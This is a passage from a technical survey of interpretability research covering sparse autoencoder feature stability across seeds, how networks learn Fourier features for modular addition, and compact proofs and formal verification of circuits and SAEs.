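In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

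By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30 percent. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

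Some of the features without a close partner were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5 percent accuracy. The feature paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A list of features from a single run can therefore omit ones that people would find useful.

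The figures depend on the cutoff. A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is a fairly generous definition of the same direction. Features can be much less stable than in these language models. In *PhysSAE*, a 2026 study of networks that solve physical equations, only 1 to 2 percent of the features had a cosine above 0.7 with their matched feature from another seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the stability of each feature separately in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with that feature's direction was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. The table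 gives some of their results. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and JumpReLU is an SAE design that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
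| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs the activations less accurately. TopK becomes less stable as it reconstructs better. JumpReLU reaches the same explained variance as the best TopK version with about a third as many unstable features, though it uses more active features per input.

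### Unstable features within a stable subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among one SAE training run's unstable features also described the unstable features of other runs well. They conclude that SAEs often learn different axes for the same region of activation space across runs.

They tested this explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, eight of them active at a time. Eighty features had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run, while a feature learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The 20 features violate the uniqueness condition for a known dictionary because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. An activation vector therefore has many possible codes that use several of these features.

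In GPT-2, the unstable features span a much larger region. Their effective number of dimensions is about 59 to 65 percent of the whole space, compared with about 80 percent for stable features. A random subspace with 60 percent of the dimensions contains, on average, 60 percent of the squared length of a random direction, so knowing that a feature lies in the shared region narrows down its direction only a little. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial data show one sufficient cause of instability, which may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

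Gerasimov and colleagues made a more stable SAE by combining features from several independently trained ones. They removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often and trained the resulting SAE briefly. Its explained variance was close to that of an ordinary SAE. But this method requires training several SAEs, and choosing features because they recur may leave out the rare ones that an auditor is looking for.

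### Larger dictionaries and more training data

Larger dictionaries share a smaller fraction of their features between seeds, but they can still contain the common features found in smaller ones. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors from Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns texts into vectors for search and comparison. At size 4,096, 72.6 percent of the directions had a match in every larger SAE. Common features were more likely than rare ones to have these matches. This fits the recovery theorem, which guarantees recovery only for the most common features.

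SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions, while principal components from the same collections shared at most 15 percent. But principal components are a weak comparison because they change with how often topics appear in the data. SAEs trained on a network with random weights would better test whether the shared directions come from training.

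Training on more data makes features recur more often, but reconstruction improves with much less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's matching rule to compare each with an SAE trained on 500 million. In the table, "same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" means that both cosines also exceed 0.7. BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs at once.

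| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was very close. When a feature from the smaller run and one from the larger run have the same partner, that is weak evidence that they are the same feature. In one such pair, the smaller run's feature responded to medical words and the larger run's to mathematical expressions and code.

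In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless the runs began with the same weights. If they shared starting weights, the match rates might be lower with independent seeds.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as data increase, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data learns the same features as one trained on all of it. The result requires that both runs use the same objective, that their training losses converge to the same long-run average, that training approaches a global minimum, and that all global minima have the same features up to order. More data helps the losses converge, but it does not guarantee the last two conditions. In the GPT-2 experiments of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8 percent as training grew to 10 billion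 tokens.

### SAEs on a random network

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Across a wide range of cosine cutoffs, most of the stable features disappeared, leaving mainly unstable ones. A language model could still write descriptions that predicted well when the random network's features would be active. The loss of stable features therefore revealed that the network was untrained, which the descriptions would not have done.

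The comparison used only one random network, so the rank test from the previous section could not give a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference. Using more random networks would allow lower p-values, but passing the test would still show only that training gave the activations a structure that SAEs find repeatedly.

Because of this instability, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

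### Good reconstruction and recurrence do not establish use

The runs with little data show that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without learning features that recur. Neither good reconstruction nor recurrence shows that the network uses the features, because an ordinary SAE is trained on one layer's activations without information about what later layers do with them.

A score calculated only from an SAE and a layer's activations cannot show which of the layer's features the network uses. Suppose a layer records in separate coordinates whether a text is French and whether it is formal, and later layers read only the first coordinate. An SAE might reconstruct both coordinates perfectly and find the same two directions with every seed, even though the network doesn't use the direction for formality. If the later layers instead read only the formality coordinate, the activations and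 the SAE would be the same, so the score would be too.

In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between describing a feature well and showing that the network uses it. They cite evidence that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Supporting a claim that the network uses a feature requires changing that feature in the network and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

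Gerasimov and colleagues tested groups of features by replacing GPT-2's activations with SAE reconstructions that left out either stable or unstable features. Leaving out stable features harmed next-word prediction much more, even when they left out four times as many unstable features to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity. This is evidence that the network relies on what the stable features represent as a group.

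However, the test averages over ordinary text, and unstable features were active on only about 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones. A feature that determines the output in one rare situation would hardly change that average, so an auditor looking for a hidden trigger cannot ignore unstable features.

A match between individual features from different seeds does not guarantee that they have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether removing a feature has the same effect as removing its match in another SAE. In three settings, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs passed. None of 4,608 randomly reassigned pairs did, so matched features are more likely than random pairs to have the same effect. But on layer 6 of DINOv2, an image model, 208 of 512 strong matches failed. When two directions have a cosine of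 0.7, about half of one's squared length lies outside the other, so two features that count as the same can have quite different effects.

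## Deriving the features a network learns: modular addition

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to judge an SAE's features by indirect tests. But for a few small tasks, they can derive the features from the training process. The best-studied case is addition modulo p, where a network receives two integers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 1.

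### How waves add numbers

Networks trained on this task usually learn Fourier features. At frequency k, the network places the number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p and represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle, so adding numbers becomes adding angles. Frequencies k and p − k differ only in the sign of the sine, which leaves (p − 1)/2 different frequencies if p is an odd prime. For each possible answer c, the network's score contains terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). Each of these terms is 1 if c is the right answer and smaller otherwise. The table gives their values for 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1.

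| Frequency | c = 1 | c = 0 or 2 | c = 3 or 6 | c = 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency already puts the right answer first, but only 0.38 ahead of the next best. With all three, the lead is 3.5.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units on all pairs of numbers modulo p = 23. After training, each neuron had a single frequency k. Its input weight for the number j was close to α cos(2πkj/p + φ), and its output weight for the answer j was close to β cos(2πkj/p + ψ), where the output phase ψ was twice the input phase φ.

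The reason for the doubled phase is easiest to see if the neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU. With ω = 2πk/p, its contribution to the score of c is then proportional to

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

The first term in the square brackets is the useful one. The other two depend on φ, so they cancel if the neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases. Three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees are enough.

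The factor in front does not cancel. If all frequencies are equally represented, it produces false peaks at c = 2a and c = 2b, as He and colleagues prove. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the scores are proportional to 1.25 for the right answer, 0.375 for the false peaks at 6 and 3, and −0.5 for the rest. The right answer still scores highest, and large enough weights bring its probability close to 1.

The ReLU network seems to work in much the same way. Replacing ReLU with x² or |x| after training left accuracy at 100 percent. Replacing it with x or x³, which have no even part, reduced accuracy to about 4 percent, roughly the level of guessing.

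### Strongest frequency first

These observations describe the trained network but don't explain why gradient descent finds this solution. Kunin and colleagues derive the features by following training from very small initial weights. They encode each number a as a fixed list x of p values, shifted by a places. Given the encodings of a and b, the network has to output x shifted by a + b places. The list x is a sum of waves, each with its own strength.

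Dormant neurons, whose weights are still tiny, hardly affect the output, so they do not influence one another. Each follows the gradient of its utility, which is the average inner product of its own output with the remaining error. Its weights change direction much faster than they grow, so the neuron aligns with a useful direction before it becomes large enough to reduce the loss. Once the active neurons have settled at a new minimum, the remaining error is different, and the dormant neurons follow a new utility. The Alternating Gradient Flows algorithm alternates between aligning the dormant neurons and minimizing the loss over the active ones.

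For modular addition, a neuron's utility is highest when its weights are cosines of the strongest frequency in x. At a given size, an aligned neuron grows at a rate proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength. If a group of at least six neurons aligns with this frequency and activates together, then at the lowest loss the group can reach, the network reproduces exactly that frequency's part of x. The utility of the remaining neurons then has the same form without this frequency, so it is highest at the next strongest one.

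In an experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the list x contained frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts that the loss falls in steps from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to 0. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its training closely matched a numerical run of the algorithm from the same initial weights.

The theorem also claims that the utility has no other local maxima, which can't be right if x contains several frequencies. If a neuron carries only a weaker frequency and a small share s of its squared weights moves to the strongest one, the utility from the weaker frequency falls in proportion to s, but the gain from the strongest grows only like s^(3/2). The total therefore falls at first, so the neuron was at a local maximum. For strengths of 10 and 5, a neuron with aligned phases and balanced weights ends at the weaker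 frequency if it starts with more than eight times as much weight there. The network should still usually learn the strongest frequency first, because neurons that carry it grow fastest, but the initial weights also affect which neurons carry which frequency.

The architecture also changes the algorithm. The network that He's team analysed uses the same input weights for a and b, whereas Kunin's neurons have separate weights for each. Separate weights let a group of neurons cancel the factor that depends on a − b, which removes the false peaks at 2a and 2b. Knowing that a network uses Fourier features is therefore not enough to tell how it combines them.

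### Frequencies compete within a neuron

Most experiments use one-hot inputs, where each number has its own input unit. In Kunin's terms, x is a single 1 followed by zeros. All its frequencies are equally strong, so the rule "strongest first" doesn't predict which one the network learns first.

He and colleagues analyse this case for squared activations and cross-entropy loss. At first the network assigns nearly equal probability to every answer, and each frequency within each neuron evolves on its own. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's input and output weights, and let D = 2φ − ψ be its phase misalignment. Then

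dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D.

A well-aligned frequency grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger. The phases also rotate towards D = 0. The product α²β sin D stays constant in these equations, so D shrinks as α and β grow. If α and β start equal and the misalignment D starts at 90 degrees, D falls to about 4 degrees by the time β has doubled.

Small initial differences between the frequencies in a neuron become large during training. Suppose two frequencies are both aligned with α² = 2β², and one starts 10 percent weaker. When the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the weaker one has grown only about ninefold. He et al. prove that if all frequencies start with equal strength, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial phases determine which frequency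 dominates.

The proof of phase alignment assumes each neuron starts with a single frequency, and it drops small error terms from the equations. It covers only early training, while the weights are still small. The squaring activation also works poorly in practice, because a few neurons grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. With ReLU, a gradient step also adds small amounts of multiples of the main frequency, and the r-th multiple's share falls roughly as 1/r².

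### The same waves from the training data

Both derivations start by writing the weights as Fourier waves, so they assume we already know which waves matter. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) obtains the waves from statistics of the training data. For each first input a, it tabulates the probability of every pair (second input, answer). For a = 2 and p = 7, the pairs (0, 2), (1, 3), ..., (6, 1) each have probability 1/7, and all others have probability 0.

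Apart from the factor 1/7, this table is a matrix that shifts a list by two places. Shifting by two and then by three is the same as shifting by three and then by two, so the matrices for different a commute. Commuting matrices of this kind share a set of eigenvectors, which for shifts are the Fourier waves. If we express the gradient using these waves, its largest terms split into separate equations for each frequency.

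Weight decay then removes frequencies that start too weak. If a frequency has the same strength q in all three weight vectors of a neuron and its phases are aligned, q follows dq/dt = Cq² − λq, where λ is the weight decay and C is a constant. The frequency grows only if q starts above λ/C.

Wang's team tested these equations with p = 7 and 50 neurons that used GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. They ran the simplified equations and actual gradient descent from the same initial weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the simplified equations predicted it correctly for 93 percent of those neurons. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would be correct about a third of the time.

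The method also works for bitwise XOR of numbers from 0 to 63, a task with a different symmetry. The common eigenvectors are Hadamard patterns, which assign 1 or −1 to each number depending on whether a chosen set of its binary digits contains an odd number of ones. In a network trained on XOR, each neuron that grew was concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern.

All three derivations are for a network with one hidden layer, and they treat training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Their other assumptions differ.

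| | Kunin and colleagues | He and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | square | square | smooth, with nonzero curvature at zero |
| Loss | squared error | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Data | all p² pairs | all p² pairs | all pairs, with error estimates for missing or wrong labels |
| Initial weights | very small, random | very small, one frequency per neuron or all equally strong | small, random |
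| Part of training | all, if neurons activate in groups | early | while the weights are small |

Nobody has proved in general that Alternating Gradient Flows matches gradient flow as the initial weights shrink to zero, even for two-layer networks. Kunin and colleagues proved it for diagonal linear networks, a much simpler class.

### What the seed decides

With one-hot inputs, no analysis of the data can predict which frequency a neuron will learn. If p is a prime above 3, multiplying every input and answer by 3 modulo p leaves the addition table the same, because 3a + 3b = 3(a + b), but turns frequency 3 into frequency 1. If the initial weights are independent draws from one distribution, they are equally likely before and after this relabelling. The same argument works for any multiplier other than 0, so over many seeds a neuron learns each frequency equally often.

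In a wide network, the full set of frequencies can still be predictable. If each of 512 neurons were assigned one of the 11 frequencies modulo 23 at random, the chance that any frequency would be missing is below 10⁻²⁰. The network that He et al. trained contained all 11. In that case, the seed mainly determines which neurons carry which frequency.

Other architectures keep only a few frequencies. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks with two hidden layers, strong weight decay and a learned vector for each number. Only three to five frequencies survived training. For each of ten sets of initial number vectors, they trained 50 networks, varying the other initial weights and the data split. A frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived, but high initial strength did not guarantee survival.

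A classifier that used each frequency's initial strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. That may be no better than always predicting that a frequency vanishes. For p = 59, a value Ding and colleagues used, there are 29 frequencies, and if four survive, that prediction is right 86 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is informative only if the test contained similar numbers of surviving and vanishing frequencies.

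Even the family of features is not guaranteed for every neuron. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) studied a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table without weight decay. Suppose the neuron is initially active only for the pair (0, 0), and its output weight for the right answer is lower than for the other answers. Its activation then raises the loss, so training reduces the activation until the neuron is inactive for all inputs and stops learning. In the symmetric case, each frequency has an equal share of the neuron's final weights, 2/(p − 1), which is a third for p = 7.

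Such starting points have positive probability when the initial weights are Gaussian, but they must become very rare as p grows, because on average half of the p² pairs activate the neuron at the start. An appendix, which a language model drafted and Memana reviewed, extends the result to ordinary gradient descent and to a neuron that stays active by memorising one pair. It does not cover Adam, minibatches or activations that are never exactly zero. The example refutes the claim that a neuron always learns one frequency, though most neurons may still do so.

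### From addition tables to larger networks

These derivations use the complete addition table as training data, so they do not explain why a network generalises to unseen pairs. When He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the pairs, the network first memorised them. It also answered (b, a) correctly if it had seen (a, b), because its architecture treats the two inputs alike, but it failed on all other new pairs. At that stage, the neurons' main frequencies were already visible, along with noise in other frequencies. Accuracy on the new pairs rose only later, as weight decay removed the noise. Wang and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, and it fitted all its training data but got none of the test pairs right. Predicting which features a network will learn therefore requires knowing the training settings as well as the task.

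For a language model, the main obstacle is that the data have no known symmetry of this kind. The Wang derivation can be applied without knowing the features in advance, but it needs matrices with common eigenvectors, and there is no reason to expect the matrices for different words to commute. The derivation also assumes that one input alone gives no information about the answer. This is true of modular addition, where knowing that a = 3 leaves every answer equally likely, but not of text, where the word "New" alone makes "York" much more likely.

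Depth is another obstacle because the features of later layers depend on those that earlier layers are still learning. Kunin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it is restricted to two layers. They also cite reports of Fourier features in large pretrained language models that do arithmetic. These reports suggest that the same family of features can appear well outside the setting the proofs cover, but no theorem predicts this for those models.

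Modular addition remains useful for testing interpretability methods, such as Lin's eigenvectors of the empirical NTK, because the expected features are known. The frequencies a network learns depend on the random seed, but they can be read directly from the trained weights and used in a compact proof about the network's accuracy.

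## Proofs about a trained network with its weights fixed

Once training ends, the weights are constants and the network's output is an explicit formula in its input. A proof about that formula does not depend on how training produced the weights.

For example, two ReLU units can compute |x₁ − x₂| as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1 and we want an upper bound on the output. Each unit outputs at most 1, so their sum is at most 2. This proof is correct, but the bound is loose, because the first unit reaches 1 only at (1, 0) and the second only at (0, 1). The inputs to the two units always have opposite signs, so at most one unit is active at a time. This gives a bound of 1, which the network reaches.

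### Compact proofs

The tighter bound came from understanding how the two units work together. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a test of explanations. A compact proof establishes a lower bound on a network's accuracy with less computation than running the network on every input. Running it on every input proves the exact accuracy, but requires no understanding and soon becomes infeasible. A better explanation should make the proof shorter or the bound tighter.

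Each proof consists of a program that calculates a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The explanation determines which shortcuts the program takes. For any part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover, the program uses the values that would reduce accuracy most. A wrong explanation can therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but the bound still holds.

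Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different seeds, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had a single attention head, which averages information from the four positions with weights that depend on their contents. The heads gave each integer about 3.4 times as much weight as an integer one smaller, and copied the integers they attended to. Even if the other three integers are each one less than the largest, the largest gets about 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 percent, of the weight.

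There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Because attention takes an average, a proof only needs to check sequences made up of the largest integer, the last integer and copies of at most one other. If the network is right on all of these, it is also right on sequences that contain several other integers. This leaves on the order of 64³ cases. A still shorter proof avoids checking every triple by finding the worst case for several parts of the network separately.

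| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different integers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, no shifting of averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Taking the worst case of each part separately loses accuracy because the worst cases can occur on different inputs, as with the bound of 2 in the two-unit network. Shifting averages between parts recovers some of that accuracy. For example, suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, with y between 0 and 1. Their separate minima are 0 and −1, which add up to −1, although the true sum is always 0. If the proof first moves −y into the other part, both minima are 0.

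Small errors are harder to bound when they pass through several matrices. A product of four matrices determines how strongly the model attends from one integer to another, and is close to a simple matrix with one main direction. When Gross and colleagues simplified the four factors separately, the worst possible combination of the leftover errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer established anything useful. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up in practice. If so, even a correct explanation of a deep network may not yield a compact proof.

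### Modular addition and permutations

Earlier explanations of networks that add modulo p identified the Fourier waves but not how the ReLU layer combines them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) observes that previous researchers had described this layer by trying every input, so their explanation was as long as the behaviour it explained. The paper argues that the layer performs numerical integration.

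Suppose, as in the network that He and colleagues trained, that a neuron with input phase φ has output phase 2φ. With ω = 2πk/p for frequency k, adding up many neurons with evenly spread phases approximates the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ)) · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = (4/3)·|cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c)),

where φ runs over a full circle. For a given a and b, the right-hand side is largest at the correct answer c. A finite set of neurons gives only an approximate integral, but the error depends on how evenly the phases are spaced, so a proof can bound it without trying every pair of numbers.

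In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) report that this idea yields bounds on the network's error in linear time. They studied networks that combine permutations. In their main example, the network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of applying both. Two earlier teams had offered different explanations of how such networks work.

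Wu and colleagues found that the score of a candidate answer z for the inputs x and y is approximately a function of x⁻¹zy⁻¹ alone, where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. For the right answer, this combination leaves every object in place, whatever x and y are. In an idealised network with exactly this symmetry, the right answer therefore leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs, so one calculation gives the margin for every pair. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones and identifies the pairs for which the difference is too small to put a wrong answer ahead.

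This proof ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it established at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues obtained no useful bound using only the earlier explanations. That is evidence for the new explanation, although someone might find a better proof based on an old one. A weak bound could also mean either that the network works differently from the explanation or that the proof's approximations are too coarse.

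### Proofs built from crosscoder features

So far, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct one automatically from a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE in which a single code reconstructs the activations of many layers. Let ε_l be a bound on the reconstruction error at layer l, and suppose that layer l increases the distance between two activation vectors by at most a factor K_l. Then we can take

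ε_l = K_l ε_{l−1} + t_l,

where t_l bounds the new error at this layer, which is the difference between the real layer's output for the reconstructed input and the crosscoder's reconstruction of that output. If every K_l is 2, every t_l is 0.1 and the initial error is zero, the bound after 12 layers is about 410.

The procedure estimates t_l with little computation by keeping only the feature that contributes most to each neuron's input and counting the contributions of all other features as error. In a standard crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the largest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total absolute contribution on average. Penalising the other contributions during crosscoder training raised this to 60 percent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. Reaching 80 percent increased the reconstruction loss by about 20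 percent.

The resulting bounds are informative within a single feed-forward layer, but they give no useful guarantee about the accuracy of the whole model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M. No one has proved that better crosscoders could give one. The measure of how strongly features interact can still help find groups of related features.

### Certified circuits

Many explanations identify a circuit, the part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of all other components, often at zero or their average, and comparing its outputs with the full network's on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) instead proves that the outputs agree across whole regions of inputs.

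A neural network verifier tries to prove that no input in a given region leads to a forbidden output. To compare a network with a circuit, one can join them into a larger network with a shared input and forbid their outputs from differing by more than a tolerance δ. A verifier can improve the bound for |x₁ − x₂| from 2 to 1 without an explanation, by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases. But the number of cases can double with every additional ReLU unit, so verifiers often compute looser bounds instead.

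The experiments used small image networks from the verification literature. Each region contained all images within a small distance of some sample images. The search removed components one at a time as long as the circuit still passed the test. The table compares a search that tests samples with one that verifies the whole region. "Holds" is the share of sample-tested circuits that stay within the tolerance throughout the region. For verified circuits, this share is 100 percent by construction.

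| Images | Components, sampled | Holds, sampled | Components, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits are only slightly larger, but the sampling search took less than a second. The components are neurons for MNIST and convolutional filters for the others.

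A second certificate guarantees that, for fixed input images, the output stays within the tolerance when the components outside the circuit take any activations that an input in the region can produce. Only 33 to 63 percent of the circuits found by setting those activations to zero or their average met this standard.

Hadad and colleagues also examine what it means for a circuit to be as small as possible. Suppose a network adds its components' outputs modulo 2 and the total always equals x₂. One component outputs x₂, and two others each output x₁. These three form a correct circuit because the copies of x₁ cancel. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, but removing both components that output x₁ leaves a smaller circuit that is also correct.

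Removing components one at a time always avoids this trap if adding components never makes a correct circuit incorrect. Hadad and colleagues prove that this condition holds when both certificates apply and the region for the other activations contains the region for the inputs. They also assume that activations taken from different inputs can always occur together. The network for |x₁ − x₂| violates this assumption because the first unit outputs 1 at (1, 0) and the second outputs 1 at (0, 1), but no input makes both output 1. Without this assumption, the proof that a circuit agrees with the network still holds, but the circuit is no longer guaranteed to be minimal.

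### Checking the circuit or a substitute

A circuit in a language model is harder to verify because attention multiplies activations together. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares several ways to check an explanation with a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions or proves that none exist.

In direct encoding, the conditions describe the circuit itself and are met only by an input on which the circuit and the proposed explanation disagree. Somani used direct encoding on a transformer with about 8,000 weights, which had to choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. For all 128 inputs of each task, he verified that the circuit chose correctly and that irrelevant changes to the input did not alter its choice. He also verified that removing any connection changed at least one answer, and that the answers stayed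 the same under small changes to the final activations.

If a circuit is too complex to encode, one can train a small ReLU network to imitate it and have the solver compare the explanation with this surrogate. The resulting proof applies only to the surrogate unless one separately checks that the surrogate and the circuit agree on every input in question. In one test, a short program for choosing quotation marks matched every example in a dataset, but the solver found a three-symbol input on which the program disagreed with both the surrogate and the circuit. The surrogate was useful here because it led to a counterexample that anyone can check on the circuit itself.

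Somani changed a network at the scale of GPT-2 to make it easier to verify. He trained a variant with simpler attention and activation functions, removed its normalisation layers and replaced two attention heads with short programs. He then adjusted only the weights that read and write these programs' outputs. The final circuit has three connections and uses one of the two programs. It passed all four checks on 1,280 listed prompts in 67 seconds.

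Suppose the correct quotation mark leads by a margin m, and the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights add up to s. If no activation changes by more than ε, the lead shrinks by at most εs, so the correct mark stays ahead when ε < m/s. With m = 0.3 and s = 20, the threshold is 0.015, which is about the smallest Somani found across the prompts.

The proof concerns the rebuilt network and does not show that the version with neural attention used the same algorithm. Before the programs were installed, the network still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly with the two heads removed, so it already had another way to choose most quotation marks. Running the circuit would also confirm its answers on the listed prompts, but the formal method adds the guarantee for the infinitely many small changes to the activations.

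### How far an SAE can be from the model

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify the networks that researchers use to interpret language models. These are SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input. For a set B of activation vectors, they call an SAE δ-equivalent to the model if

|hⱼ − SAE(h)ⱼ| ≤ δ for every h in B and every coordinate j.

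For a transcoder, the same condition applies to the difference between its output and the feed-forward layer's.

Their main theorem covers boxes, sets in which each coordinate varies independently within a given range. If their algorithm accepts a value of δ, the condition holds everywhere in the box. The algorithm calculates the range of each feature's input, encloses the activation function between two parallel lines over that range, and combines the results into a bound on the error. For d activation coordinates and D features, this takes time proportional to d²D, while a direct calculation would take time proportional to dD², which is 32 times as much for their GPT-2 SAE. If the algorithm rejects a value, the condition may still hold, because the enclosure includes outputs that never occur.

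The same ranges guarantee a limit on how much the explanation can change. A feature among the 20 strongest at the original activation vector is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 other features can reach its lowest possible value within the box. If s features are certain to stay, the overlap between the old and new top-20 lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) is at least s/(40 − s).

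A box can make these ranges very wide. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the absolute values of a random unit vector's entries add up to about 22, so if every coordinate can vary by 0.1 either way, the input to a feature with such a direction can vary by about 2.2 either way. Like the separate bounds for the two ReLU units, the box includes combinations of values that no real sentence produces.

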